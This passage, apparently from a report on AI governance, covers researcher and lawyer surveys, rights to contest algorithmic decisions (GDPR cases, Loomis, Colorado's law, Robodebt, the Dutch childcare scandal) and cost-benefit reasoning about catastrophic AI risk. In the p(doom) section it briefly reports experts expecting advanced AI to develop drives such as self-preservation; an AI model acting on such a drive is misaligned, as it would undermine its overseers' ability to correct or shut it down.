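This finding by Bo and colleagues probably doesn't hold generally, because they recruited mainly from a 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI, which brings the two communities together. People who dismiss the other community's views are less likely to attend. In the sample, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. The researchers all have experience of human research, and they accept that the strongest sceptics of such research may be missing from the interviews.

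Money explains some of the gap between what researchers value and what they do. Respondents ranked lack of time as the biggest barrier and lack of funding second. One interviewee said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI. Legal hearings produce some of the same evidence as a by-product, but only from people who manage to bring a case.

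### What lawyers think law can do

These studies provide little evidence about lawyers specifically. The two collections group papers by venue, laboratory or keyword, not by the authors' degrees. The first study counts a law professor who publishes at FAccT as an ethics researcher and a lawyer at a safety laboratory as a safety researcher. Law is not one of Bo and colleagues' four research areas.

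*Protecting Future Generations* (2021), Martínez and Winter's international survey of legal academics, found that they generally believe legal action taken today can affect the long-term future and existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or any other permanent loss of a worthwhile future. This conflicts with the view that the legal profession thinks about harm only after it happens.

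Some courts were moving in the same direction. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against a national climate law partly for the sake of future generations. But someone can believe that law can help and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, or refuse to give up the right to a hearing to prevent one. The survey was also a working paper of the Legal Priorities Project, which wants lawyers to work on such risks, so the researchers had an interest in the answer.

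John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, studied the same group in *Existential Advocacy* (2024). The paper draws on 53 interviews with the group's members and with legal and political advocates elsewhere. He also sat in on 59 of the group's online meetings over five months in 2021 and 2022.

Lawyers who want social change usually start with a cause they care about or a community that asks for help. The lawyers whom Bliss observed start by asking which problem in the world they should work on. They rank causes by three criteria:

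- importance, or how many people a problem affects and how badly;
- neglect, or how little attention it already gets;
- tractability, or how feasible it is to reduce the problem at an acceptable cost.

The method comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

Early in the study, the group preferred working on engineered pandemics to working on AI. It rated both as important and neglected, but thought lawsuits over unsafe laboratories were more likely to work than anything lawyers could do about AI. It moved towards AI when new legal and political opportunities appeared. The members applied the same reasoning to small decisions. Before commenting on a United Nations declaration, they discussed at length what would happen if they didn't, and what else they could do with the time.

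The safety researcher in the release case, who compares precautions by what each one saves, would recognise all of this, and so would the judges who took the Manne course. But lawyers and effective altruists have not always got on well. One participant told Bliss that the movement used to believe that "litigation is useless, law is useless", and its advisers had encouraged law students to take well-paid jobs and donate the money.

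The lawyers' professional habits reappeared when they discussed whom they answered to. People who don't exist yet cannot instruct a lawyer or dismiss her. One participant suggested "internal accountability", meaning the integrity of the group's own moral reasoning and its commitment to having an effect. This isn't accountability on Bovens's definition, because no forum can question the lawyers or impose consequences. Several participants were uneasy about this too, and some doubted that they could claim to represent future generations. Participants also worried that a lawyer who brings a case for its effect on the next century may neglect what her living client needs now. An internal document warned against repeating this mistake, which lawyers had made in some civil rights litigation.

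Bliss discloses that he broadly agrees that existential risk matters, took an active part in the group's strategy discussions and invited members to comment on a draft. His closeness to the group gave him access that a sceptic might not have had, though he concedes that it probably influenced some of his interpretations. The study is good evidence that people with legal training can reason about outcomes in this formal way. It can't show how common such people are, because he looked for them where they had gathered. He asked participants how they had become interested in existential risk, but their recollections can't separate the effect of law school from the views they brought to it.

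Both lawyer studies are also old for this subject. Martínez and Winter published in 2021, and Bliss finished his formal observation in 2022, before most lawyers had used a capable chatbot. Lawyers who doubted then that AI was tractable may have become more or less doubtful since.

None of these studies isolates the effect of legal training on views about AI policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether some of the tension between ethics and safety comes from the disciplines each field draws on. Researchers could test part of this by adapting the Yale experiment by Fisman and colleagues, asking students with randomly assigned instructors about licences or liability for frontier models. That would compare styles of legal teaching. To measure the effect of going to law school at all, they would need to compare similar people who did and didn't go, such as applicants just above and just below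 an admissions cutoff.

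## How people contest decisions made by algorithms

The applicant in the benefits case has to learn that a system scored her, get reasons, see her records, obtain a human review and go through an appeal before she is paid. If she is stopped at an early step, the later ones are no use to her, since she can't dispute a score she doesn't know about.

### Why an ordinary hearing was not enough

Citron based her argument in *Technological Due Process* partly on cases like Colorado's. The state automated its benefits system in 2004, and programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. An ordinary hearing could correct the result for one family, but the system would still use the faulty rule to deny benefits to others.

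Citron wanted each system to keep an audit trail of the rules it had applied in each case. She also proposed teaching hearing officers about automation bias, the tendency to believe a computer over other evidence, and requiring them to explain in detail why they had relied on a computer. She argued that judges applying the cost test in *Mathews* should count everyone a corrected rule would help, because paying an expert to inspect the code can seem too expensive when weighed against one applicant's benefits.

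Kaminski and Urban argue for a similar right against private companies, to which the constitutional guarantee of due process mostly doesn't apply. One of their models is an American law on credit card bills. A customer who disputes a charge in writing within 60 days can withhold the disputed amount, and the card company has to acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and settle it within two billing cycles. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "contest the decision" but hardly any detail about how to do it. An open standard can adapt to new technology, but it leaves companies to design the procedure for handling complaints against them.

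Kaminski and Urban also distinguish laws that create only a procedure for contesting decisions from laws that define what makes a decision wrong. A billing dispute usually has a clear answer, because the customer either bought the thing or didn't. A "risk" score may not have one, in which case an applicant can contest the score but has no definite error to prove.

### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In practice, this bans such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises them. Under the first two exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. A benefits agency would more likely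 rely on the third, which requires the authorising law to include suitable safeguards. The rights of an applicant for benefits would therefore depend heavily on the safeguards in her country's law.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder to use the word "solely" to avoid the rules on automated decisions. The case is usually called *SCHUFA*, after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the bank could not have explained a score it hadn't calculated, and SCHUFA would have owed no explanation because it had decided nothing.

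The judges saw a gap in legal protection here. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes their observation that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". They held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. On this reasoning, a vendor that scores benefits applicants could be making decisions about them, even if an official clicks "confirm" each time. It is less clear how much reliance counts as drawing strongly. If an official departed from the score in one case out of three, the question would be much harder than it was for the bank.

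The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with the next step, getting reasons for the decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check found her creditworthiness too low. The information she then got from the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, suggested that her credit was good. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and an Austrian court asked the CJEU what that phrase meant.

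The CJEU ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how far the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not be. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the company also has to explain the mismatch between the two profiles, because she needs that explanation to contest the decision. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs her interests against the company's.

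In the benefits case, such an explanation might show that the system had counted a one-time gift from the applicant's sister as monthly income, and that she would have passed without it. She would then know which bank statement to bring. The explanation would help her less if every record was correct but the cutoff was unreasonable, because it would show how the system reached its result but not whether the agency was entitled to use that cutoff. If the agency still refused to change its decision, she could complain to the data protection authority or go to court, and she might claim damages. The EU AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems.

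### American law

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence. He had pleaded guilty to two charges after police connected him with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from data about groups of offenders. COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned this at sentencing. Loomis argued that he couldn't test the scores because the developer kept its method secret, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence.

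The court ruled against Loomis. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the tool, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it forbade judges to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required written warnings in reports that include the scores, including that the developer doesn't disclose how it weighs factors and that some studies had raised concerns about the treatment of minority offenders. Loomis could therefore see the inputs and the result but not how the tool turned one into the other, which is the kind of explanation the CJEU later required from Dun & Bradstreet. The warnings are a poor substitute for that explanation, because a judge who reads them learns to be careful with the score but not whether it is too high or too low.

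American legislatures can go further than the constitutional minimum. Colorado tried to in 2024, when it passed the country's first comprehensive state law on AI. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law*, 2026). In May 2026, they replaced the law before it took effect.

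The new version, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) gives the example of a manager who reads an AI ranking of job applicants and mostly interviews those at the top. The Colorado law may cover this use of AI, whereas under the GDPR someone would have to argue about whether the decision was solely automated.

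Legislators gave up other protections in exchange for this breadth. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists what they dropped, including the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the annual impact assessment and the company's risk management programme. These duties covered the whole system and applied even if nobody complained, whereas the main remaining duties apply to individual decisions. A reader who judges governance by outcomes might well have kept the system-wide duties instead.

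A business must now give notice beforehand, although a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain how the person can exercise her rights. She can correct factual errors in her data, but not the score itself. She can also ask for human review, which the business must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision and enough information to understand the system's output, and must not default to it. But the business chooses the reviewer, and the statute doesn't bar it from choosing someone who took part in the original decision.

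The benefits applicant may not get even this much. Public benefits are on the list, but the duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", so it isn't clear whether a state agency running its own system has to comply.

Enforcement is the statute's weakest part. It creates no new right to sue, although people can still sue under existing discrimination law. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 he must usually give a business 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post.

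A lawsuit by the AI company xAI may delay enforcement of Colorado's right to human review. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the state adopted final rules in late November, which gave xAI 28 days to ask a federal court to block the law. Under an order that both sides requested, the attorney general will not act on violations that occur before the court rules on xAI's request or within 14 days afterward. If a company violates someone's right to human review in January, nobody might ever enforce it.

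### Whether human review corrects errors

European and Colorado law both rely on a person to catch an algorithm's mistakes. Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, thinks this reliance is misplaced. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to tell an algorithm's good advice from bad, and they sometimes override it in ways that add bias. Human oversight also reassures people, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, then blame the official overseeing it when it fails. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they use the system, and to release that evidence for public review.

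In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The participants followed a discriminatory system about as readily as a fair one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks.

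But automation bias doesn't appear everywhere. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert who gave the same advice. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a natural experiment at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a fault had caused the system to display some wrong risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about each family, which people in laboratory studies often lack.

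Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who see a recommendation before deciding. On appeal, by contrast, someone has told the reviewer that the decision is wrong and may have brought a document to prove it. That should make review after a complaint more effective than routine oversight, though none of these studies tested this.

Regulators also have to decide how to recognise a good review. At an October 2026 hearing on Colorado's rules, one question was whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether the reviewer changes the outcome, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). But a reviewer can spend an hour on every file and still approve everything the system produces, and a target for reversals would reward reviewers for undoing correct decisions. A better check would be to include some files with known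 errors and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Two benefits scandals

The Netherlands and Australia both had appeals, and in both countries they took years to stop the harm.

The Dutch tax administration paid childcare benefits in advance and checked them later. If parents made even a small mistake, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, officials could reclaim the whole amount, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the administration also used a self-learning model to select applications for checking, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the officials who checked a selected application received no information about why the model had flagged it. An early official estimate put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised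 more than 40,000 victims.

Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so appeals often confirmed the injustice. The scandal came to light partly because one lawyer, Eva González Pérez, represented many families who used the same childminding agency and noticed how similar their cases were. The national ombudsman took up their complaint and published a critical report in 2017. Journalists and members of parliament kept investigating, a parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. The model was only partly responsible for the harm, since the repayment rule would have ruined families however officials had selected them.

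Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple averaging, not machine learning. From 2016 the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported while on benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months unemployed on benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and so would appear to owe money. People in this position had to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

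In early 2017, tribunal members began ruling that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted the result for each person who had appealed but continued as before with everyone else. It didn't appeal these rulings to the tribunal's next level, where decisions were public. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero, which left her with little to sue over. A second case, brought by Deanna Amato, led to a court order in November 2019 declaring her debt unlawful. Officials had claimed about A$2,750 from her and later calculated that she owed A$1.48.

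The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had recovered A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, settled a class action for A$112 million and agreed in 2025 to pay a further A$475 million. The tribunal had reached the right conclusion more than two years before the scheme stopped. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum that could judge the agency and impose a consequence, but only for one person at a time, which the agency could tolerate indefinitely.

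### Harms that an appeal cannot reach

Some errors cost each person too little to be worth appealing. If a pricing tool overcharges ten million customers by $3 each, the company gains $30 million, but no sensible customer would spend an afternoon recovering $3. An individual right to human review therefore does very little to correct such errors. A class action or a regulator can add the losses together, as the Robodebt lawyers did with much larger ones.

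Other harms go uncontested because the person harmed is unaware of them or has died. A woman who never sees a job advertisement because software showed it only to men doesn't know she missed it, and Colorado's statute doesn't cover advertising. Relatives of people who had killed themselves after receiving Robodebt notices gave evidence to a royal commission. An estate can recover the money in such a case, but the person who received the notice can no longer contest the debt.

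A remedy cannot always undo the harm. If Loomis had won after serving his sentence, no court could have given him back those years. More than 1,600 children of families affected by the Dutch scandal were living in care at some point between 2015 and 2021. Statistics Netherlands did not find that the scandal had made placement in care more likely, but if it did for even a few of them, compensation came much too late. *Goldberg* dealt with this problem by requiring the hearing to come before the decision, which works only if officials know who should get one.

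When harm results from the release of an AI model, the people harmed have no algorithmic decision to contest. A hospital that is attacked using the model, for example, can sue but has no decision to appeal. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* points out that rights such as notice and explanation can cover hiring, credit and tenant screening together because the systems involved all help to make decisions about people. A general-purpose model might help with a loan decision, a children's story and a computer program, which don't involve a common type of decision that such rights could cover.

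Where people can appeal, though, Robodebt supports Landau and colleagues' point that contesting decisions helps to uncover systemic errors. A challenge to one debt of A$2,750 helped end a scheme that had wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people. The case also suggests that information from appeals is useful only if someone records why each appeal succeeded, looks for the same fault in other files and has the power to make the agency correct them.

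Successful appeals are a biased sample. The health research organisation KFF found that private Medicare plans in the United States denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of these denials, and the plans wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones they reconsidered. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so these figures don't show that four in five of all denials were wrong. But the high reversal rate is a good reason to check a random sample of the 88% that weren't appealed, and a benefits agency could do the same with its uncontested refusals.

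An agency can learn in this way because it makes thousands of similar decisions and can repay most of the people it wrongs. The company in the release case has no small, correctable errors to learn from, and the first successful complaint about its decision might come after the attack.

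## Weighing catastrophes of unknown probability

The company in the release case has no record of past errors, so anyone judging its precaution has to rely on an estimate of expected loss. On the assumed numbers, the precaution is narrowly justified because it costs $400 million and reduces expected losses by $500 million a year.

If p is the yearly chance of the attack, the precaution is worth p × ½ × $1 trillion a year. That equals the $400 million cost when p is 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. Below this break-even probability, the precaution costs more than it saves.

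| Yearly chance of attack | Yearly value of the precaution | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | +$4.6 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | +$100 million |
| 1 in 1,250 | $400 million | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | −$395 million |

Two people who disagree only about the probability of the catastrophe can differ a thousandfold on what the precaution is worth. The other inputs matter too. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, the precaution breaks even if it removes 40% of the risk instead of half.

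A regulator who can't choose between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 can average them, weighting each by how much she believes it. With 8% confidence in the higher figure and 92% in the lower, the average is about 1 in 1,240, just high enough to justify the precaution. She may have to act on the higher estimate even though she thinks it is very probably wrong. Averaging also gives a lot of influence to whoever supplies the high number. On an equally weighted panel of twelve, one member who says 1 in 100 adds more to the average than the other eleven combined if they all say 1 in 100,000.

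### Where the probabilities come from

Insurers can price fire insurance because they have records of many past house fires. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an existential one. People therefore give personal estimates, often called p(doom). According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), estimates from well-known researchers range from 0% to almost 100%.

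In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) from MIT and the University of Queensland tried to be more systematic. They questioned 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

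Assuming no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. Their average for weapons and cyberattacks, the category closest to the release case, was 21%. With "pragmatic" safeguards it fell to 12%, a cut of a little over two-fifths. This makes it somewhat plausible that a precaution could halve the risk, although the survey didn't specify the safeguards and the experts may have imagined different ones.

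Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The survey behind that figure doesn't quite support this, because its definition of catastrophe also includes an attack that costs $100 billion and kills nobody.

The regulator can't put 21% into the release calculation either. Spread evenly over five years, it comes to a bit under 5% a year for all the world's AI systems combined. If 50 models shared that risk equally, each would carry roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance a year, and the precaution would barely pass. If 500 models shared it, the precaution would fail badly. Nobody knows how many models to divide the risk among, and the models surely don't share it equally.

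The experts' figures may also be too high. Some of the experts volunteered, and each rated only risks in their own specialty, where they may be especially worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030 for a far worse event, with 800 million deaths instead of one million. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. That may be good enough for ranking risks, but in the release case the assumed probability differs by only a factor of 1.25 from the one at which the precaution stops being worthwhile.

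More discussion might not narrow the range of estimates much. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The first group tended to know less about safety research, and Field suggests that some of their scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with that research.

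The evidence for this explanation is thin. One concept in the survey was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all seek things like their own survival. Familiarity with it correlated only weakly (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and the causation may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Participants' views barely changed when Field gave them a short passage to read. Only about 10% of the people he invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so people can evidently agree that a risk deserves attention while disagreeing about its size.

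### Losses without a ceiling

The calculations so far stop at a loss of $1 trillion. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when nobody knows the limit on the damage. His answer became known as the dismal theorem.

Weitzman's theorem concerns "fat tails", where the probability of an extreme outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose a loss ten times larger is always ten times less likely, so that a $10 trillion loss has a 1 in 10,000 chance and a $100 trillion loss a 1 in 100,000 chance. Each step adds another $1 billion to the expected loss, and the total grows for as long as the steps continue. If a loss ten times larger were a hundred times less likely, the steps would add $1 billion, $100 million, $10 million and so on, and the total would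 settle at about $1.11 billion. The theorem measures harm in welfare instead of dollars. A dollar matters more to people the closer they are to having nothing, so expected harm can be infinite even when the expected dollar loss is finite.

Weitzman thought tails were fat because people can learn so little from experience about events they have never seen. For the climate, he assumed a 1% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 20°C of warming, and he described such figures as "unbelievably crude". There is even less evidence for estimating the worst that a frontier AI model could do.

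An infinite expected loss can't guide a decision, so Weitzman capped it using a price, roughly what society would pay to reduce the risk of civilisation ending. The result depends heavily on that price, which, like the probability of catastrophe, nobody can observe.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, thought the theorem had limited use. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), he accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem's conditions do not apply to many uncertain situations. Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* repeats his example of an asteroid, in which the usual assumption about risk aversion implies that society should spend almost without limit to deflect it, however small the chance of impact.

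Blocking the model's release might also have an unlimited downside, if the model would have helped scientists stop a pandemic. When the possible losses are infinite either way, comparing them can't show which choice is better. Weitzman's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. An analyst who ignores extreme outcomes because they are unlikely may be leaving out most of the expected loss.

### Precaution and the worst case

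Environmental law handles poor evidence with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not by itself rule out protective measures. A widely used version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers threats of serious or irreversible damage and refers to cost-effective measures. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected these in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) because every option carries risks, including doing nothing. A regulator who had to avoid every unproven danger could neither allow nor block the model's release, because blocking it might prevent a vaccine researcher from doing work that patients need.

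Sunstein later defended a narrower principle in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that it makes sense to guard against worst cases when outcomes could be catastrophic. Two of his three reasons are that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of enormous losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Both are reasons to do the expected-loss calculation properly. Only his third reason, that people sometimes face uncertainty instead of measurable risk, suggests a need for a different method.

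Economists call this condition Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks that the pure form is rare in regulation but that AI may be an example. A regulator who knows at least the range of a rule's benefits can check whether they exceed its cost at both ends. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, she should adopt it. In the release case, the cost is $400 million and the benefits run from $5 million to $5 billion, so the check gives different answers at the two ends.

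She could use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the release case, this rule counts against the precaution. The attack can still happen after the company pays for the precaution, so the worst outcome with it is the attack plus a $400 million bill. The precaution only makes the attack less likely, and maximin ignores probabilities. To follow the rule, the regulator would have to block the release, and even that removes the worst case only if no competitor releases something similar.

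The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous in his theory of justice, thought it suited only situations in which people cannot estimate the probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the chance, and could hardly accept the bad outcomes. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic.

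Sunstein replies that people usually do care about the gains. Eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate large improvements in health and wealth. He wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions roughly without knowing probabilities. This test would justify blocking a dangerous model that does little its predecessor couldn't. It is much less useful for a model that might cure diseases but also help attackers. Sunstein seems aware of the problem, since he calls the end of his essay a "(mildly desperate) request for help".

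### Acting without a reliable number

Richard Posner, an American judge and leading figure in law and economics, thought cost-benefit analysis could work for catastrophes. In his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, he put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he regarded as low. He then considered a 1 in 10 million yearly chance that particle accelerator experiments would destroy the Earth. The expected loss is $60 million a year, large enough to affect whether the experiments are worth running.

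Posner also ran the calculation backwards. Dividing the amount spent on prevention by the loss it would prevent gives the lowest probability at which the spending makes sense. If the company refuses the $400 million precaution, it is acting as though the chance of an attack were below 1 in 1,250, or as though other people would bear most of the losses. A regulator can ask the company to defend whichever assumption it holds. The regulator still doesn't know the true probability, but somebody now has to justify an estimate, which a lawyer who cares about accountability would also want.

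Michael Livermore, a law professor, thinks the main problem is who calculates costs and benefits, and when. In the United States, agencies choose what to regulate, and the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) then reviews the costs and benefits of their proposals. If no agency proposes a rule, nobody does this calculation. Livermore argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022) that government contributes to catastrophic risk far more by failing to act than by acting badly.

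He gives legal, political and psychological reasons for this neglect. No agency clearly had responsibility for advanced AI when he wrote. Most of the potential victims can't vote, because they live abroad or aren't born yet. People also tend to ignore small probabilities, even ones that add up. For example, a 1 in a million yearly chance of an asteroid strike becomes about 5% over 50,000 years.

Livermore proposes a presidential order requiring each agency to look for catastrophic risks within its remit. After public comment, a working group convened by OIRA would recommend new rules or laws within 300 days. He offers some evidence that OIRA can push agencies to act. Under George W. Bush, it sent them a dozen public "prompt letters", one of which urged the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fat.

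Livermore would keep cost-benefit analysis as the test, partly because officials might think a precautionary review was outside OIRA's job. His process would make agencies consider risks that they now have little reason to examine, but they would still not know how probable those risks are. A later president could also cancel the process, as happened to a related reform. In 2023 the Biden administration's draft guidance on cost-benefit analysis included a footnote about catastrophic risks to future generations. LawAI (2023), the institute that published Livermore's paper, welcomed the footnote. In 2025 the Trump administration revoked the finished guidance and restored the 2003 version.

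### The European proportionality test

European judges would approach a mandatory precaution differently. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows a law to limit a right if the law respects the essence of that right, pursues a legitimate aim and is proportionate, meaning suitable, necessary and not excessive. If the EU made the $400 million precaution compulsory, the company could sue, relying on its freedom to conduct a business.

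Preventing large cyberattacks is clearly a legitimate aim. The precaution is suitable if it contributes to that aim even partly, so halving the risk is enough. The company could still object if the law exempted equally dangerous models, because judges expect a measure to pursue its aim consistently.

The company would have a stronger argument on necessity. It could point to the tighter access checks, which would prevent $450 million of expected loss and cost only $50 million. But a measure fails the necessity test only if a less burdensome one would work equally well, and the checks would prevent slightly less harm. On a strict reading, the legislature may therefore require the precaution, even though the company would pay $350 million more to prevent another $50 million of expected loss.

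Judges could correct this at the last step, where they ask whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit. They could also count the burden on legitimate users who lose access. But on complex technical questions, EU judges usually overturn a legislature's choice only if it is manifestly inappropriate, so the company would struggle to win.

In 2002, Pfizer lost a challenge (Case T-13/99) to an EU ban on adding virginiamycin, an antibiotic it made, to animal feed to speed growth. The EU's Council had imposed the ban out of concern that resistant bacteria could spread from animals to people, although the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk, supported only by conjecture, does not justify a precautionary measure. But it held that the authorities need not wait for conclusive proof, and that they had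 enough evidence here. It described cost-benefit analysis as one expression of proportionality in decisions about risk.

The *Pfizer* judgment requires a different kind of evidence than an expected-loss calculation does. A survey average of 21% might look like conjecture to a judge, because it doesn't explain how the harm would happen. An experiment in which a model helped novices break into a realistic copy of a hospital's network would be much better evidence, even if nobody could convert it into a yearly probability. The requirement also stops a regulator from citing a merely imaginable catastrophe to justify unlimited spending. But a correct warning about a new type of attack might fail the test because no data exist yet.

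### Whether rights can yield to welfare

The last step of proportionality is to weigh a right against a public benefit, and some philosophers consider this a mistake. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps" over ordinary appeals to the general good. He thought a right doesn't protect anyone if the state can override it whenever the total gain is large enough. Robert Alexy, a German legal theorist, defends weighing. On his account, the more a measure harms a right, the more important its purpose has to be.

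Germany's Constitutional Court refused to weigh lives in this way in 2006. It struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane to save people on the ground. The court reasoned that the state would be treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, however many people on the ground were at risk.

Many philosophers who think rights resist trade-offs make an exception when the alternative is catastrophic. This exception is harder to apply when the catastrophe will probably not happen, as with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, but it isn't obvious that the state may go as far to eliminate this risk as it may to save 1,000 people from certain death.

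The people exposed to an attack have rights too. An absolute right against any added risk would forbid driving, so the right must apply only above some level of danger. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to life after a methane explosion at a rubbish tip killed 39 people in nearby homes. Experts had warned the authorities about methane two years earlier. A state can therefore violate rights by tolerating a danger it knows about. But the Turkish authorities knew the place, the mechanism and the people at risk, while a regulator in the release case may know none of these precisely.

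Many AI precautions mainly cost companies money, and few people would treat a company's freedom to release a model as a right that overrides other concerns. Monitoring everyone's conversations with a model, or locking out the vaccine researcher without explanation, raises a more serious problem. A defender of rights could accept some monitoring and still insist that the researcher receive notice, reasons and an appeal. The burden of providing these would be very small compared with the losses that the monitoring is supposed to prevent.

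### Setting a limit on risk

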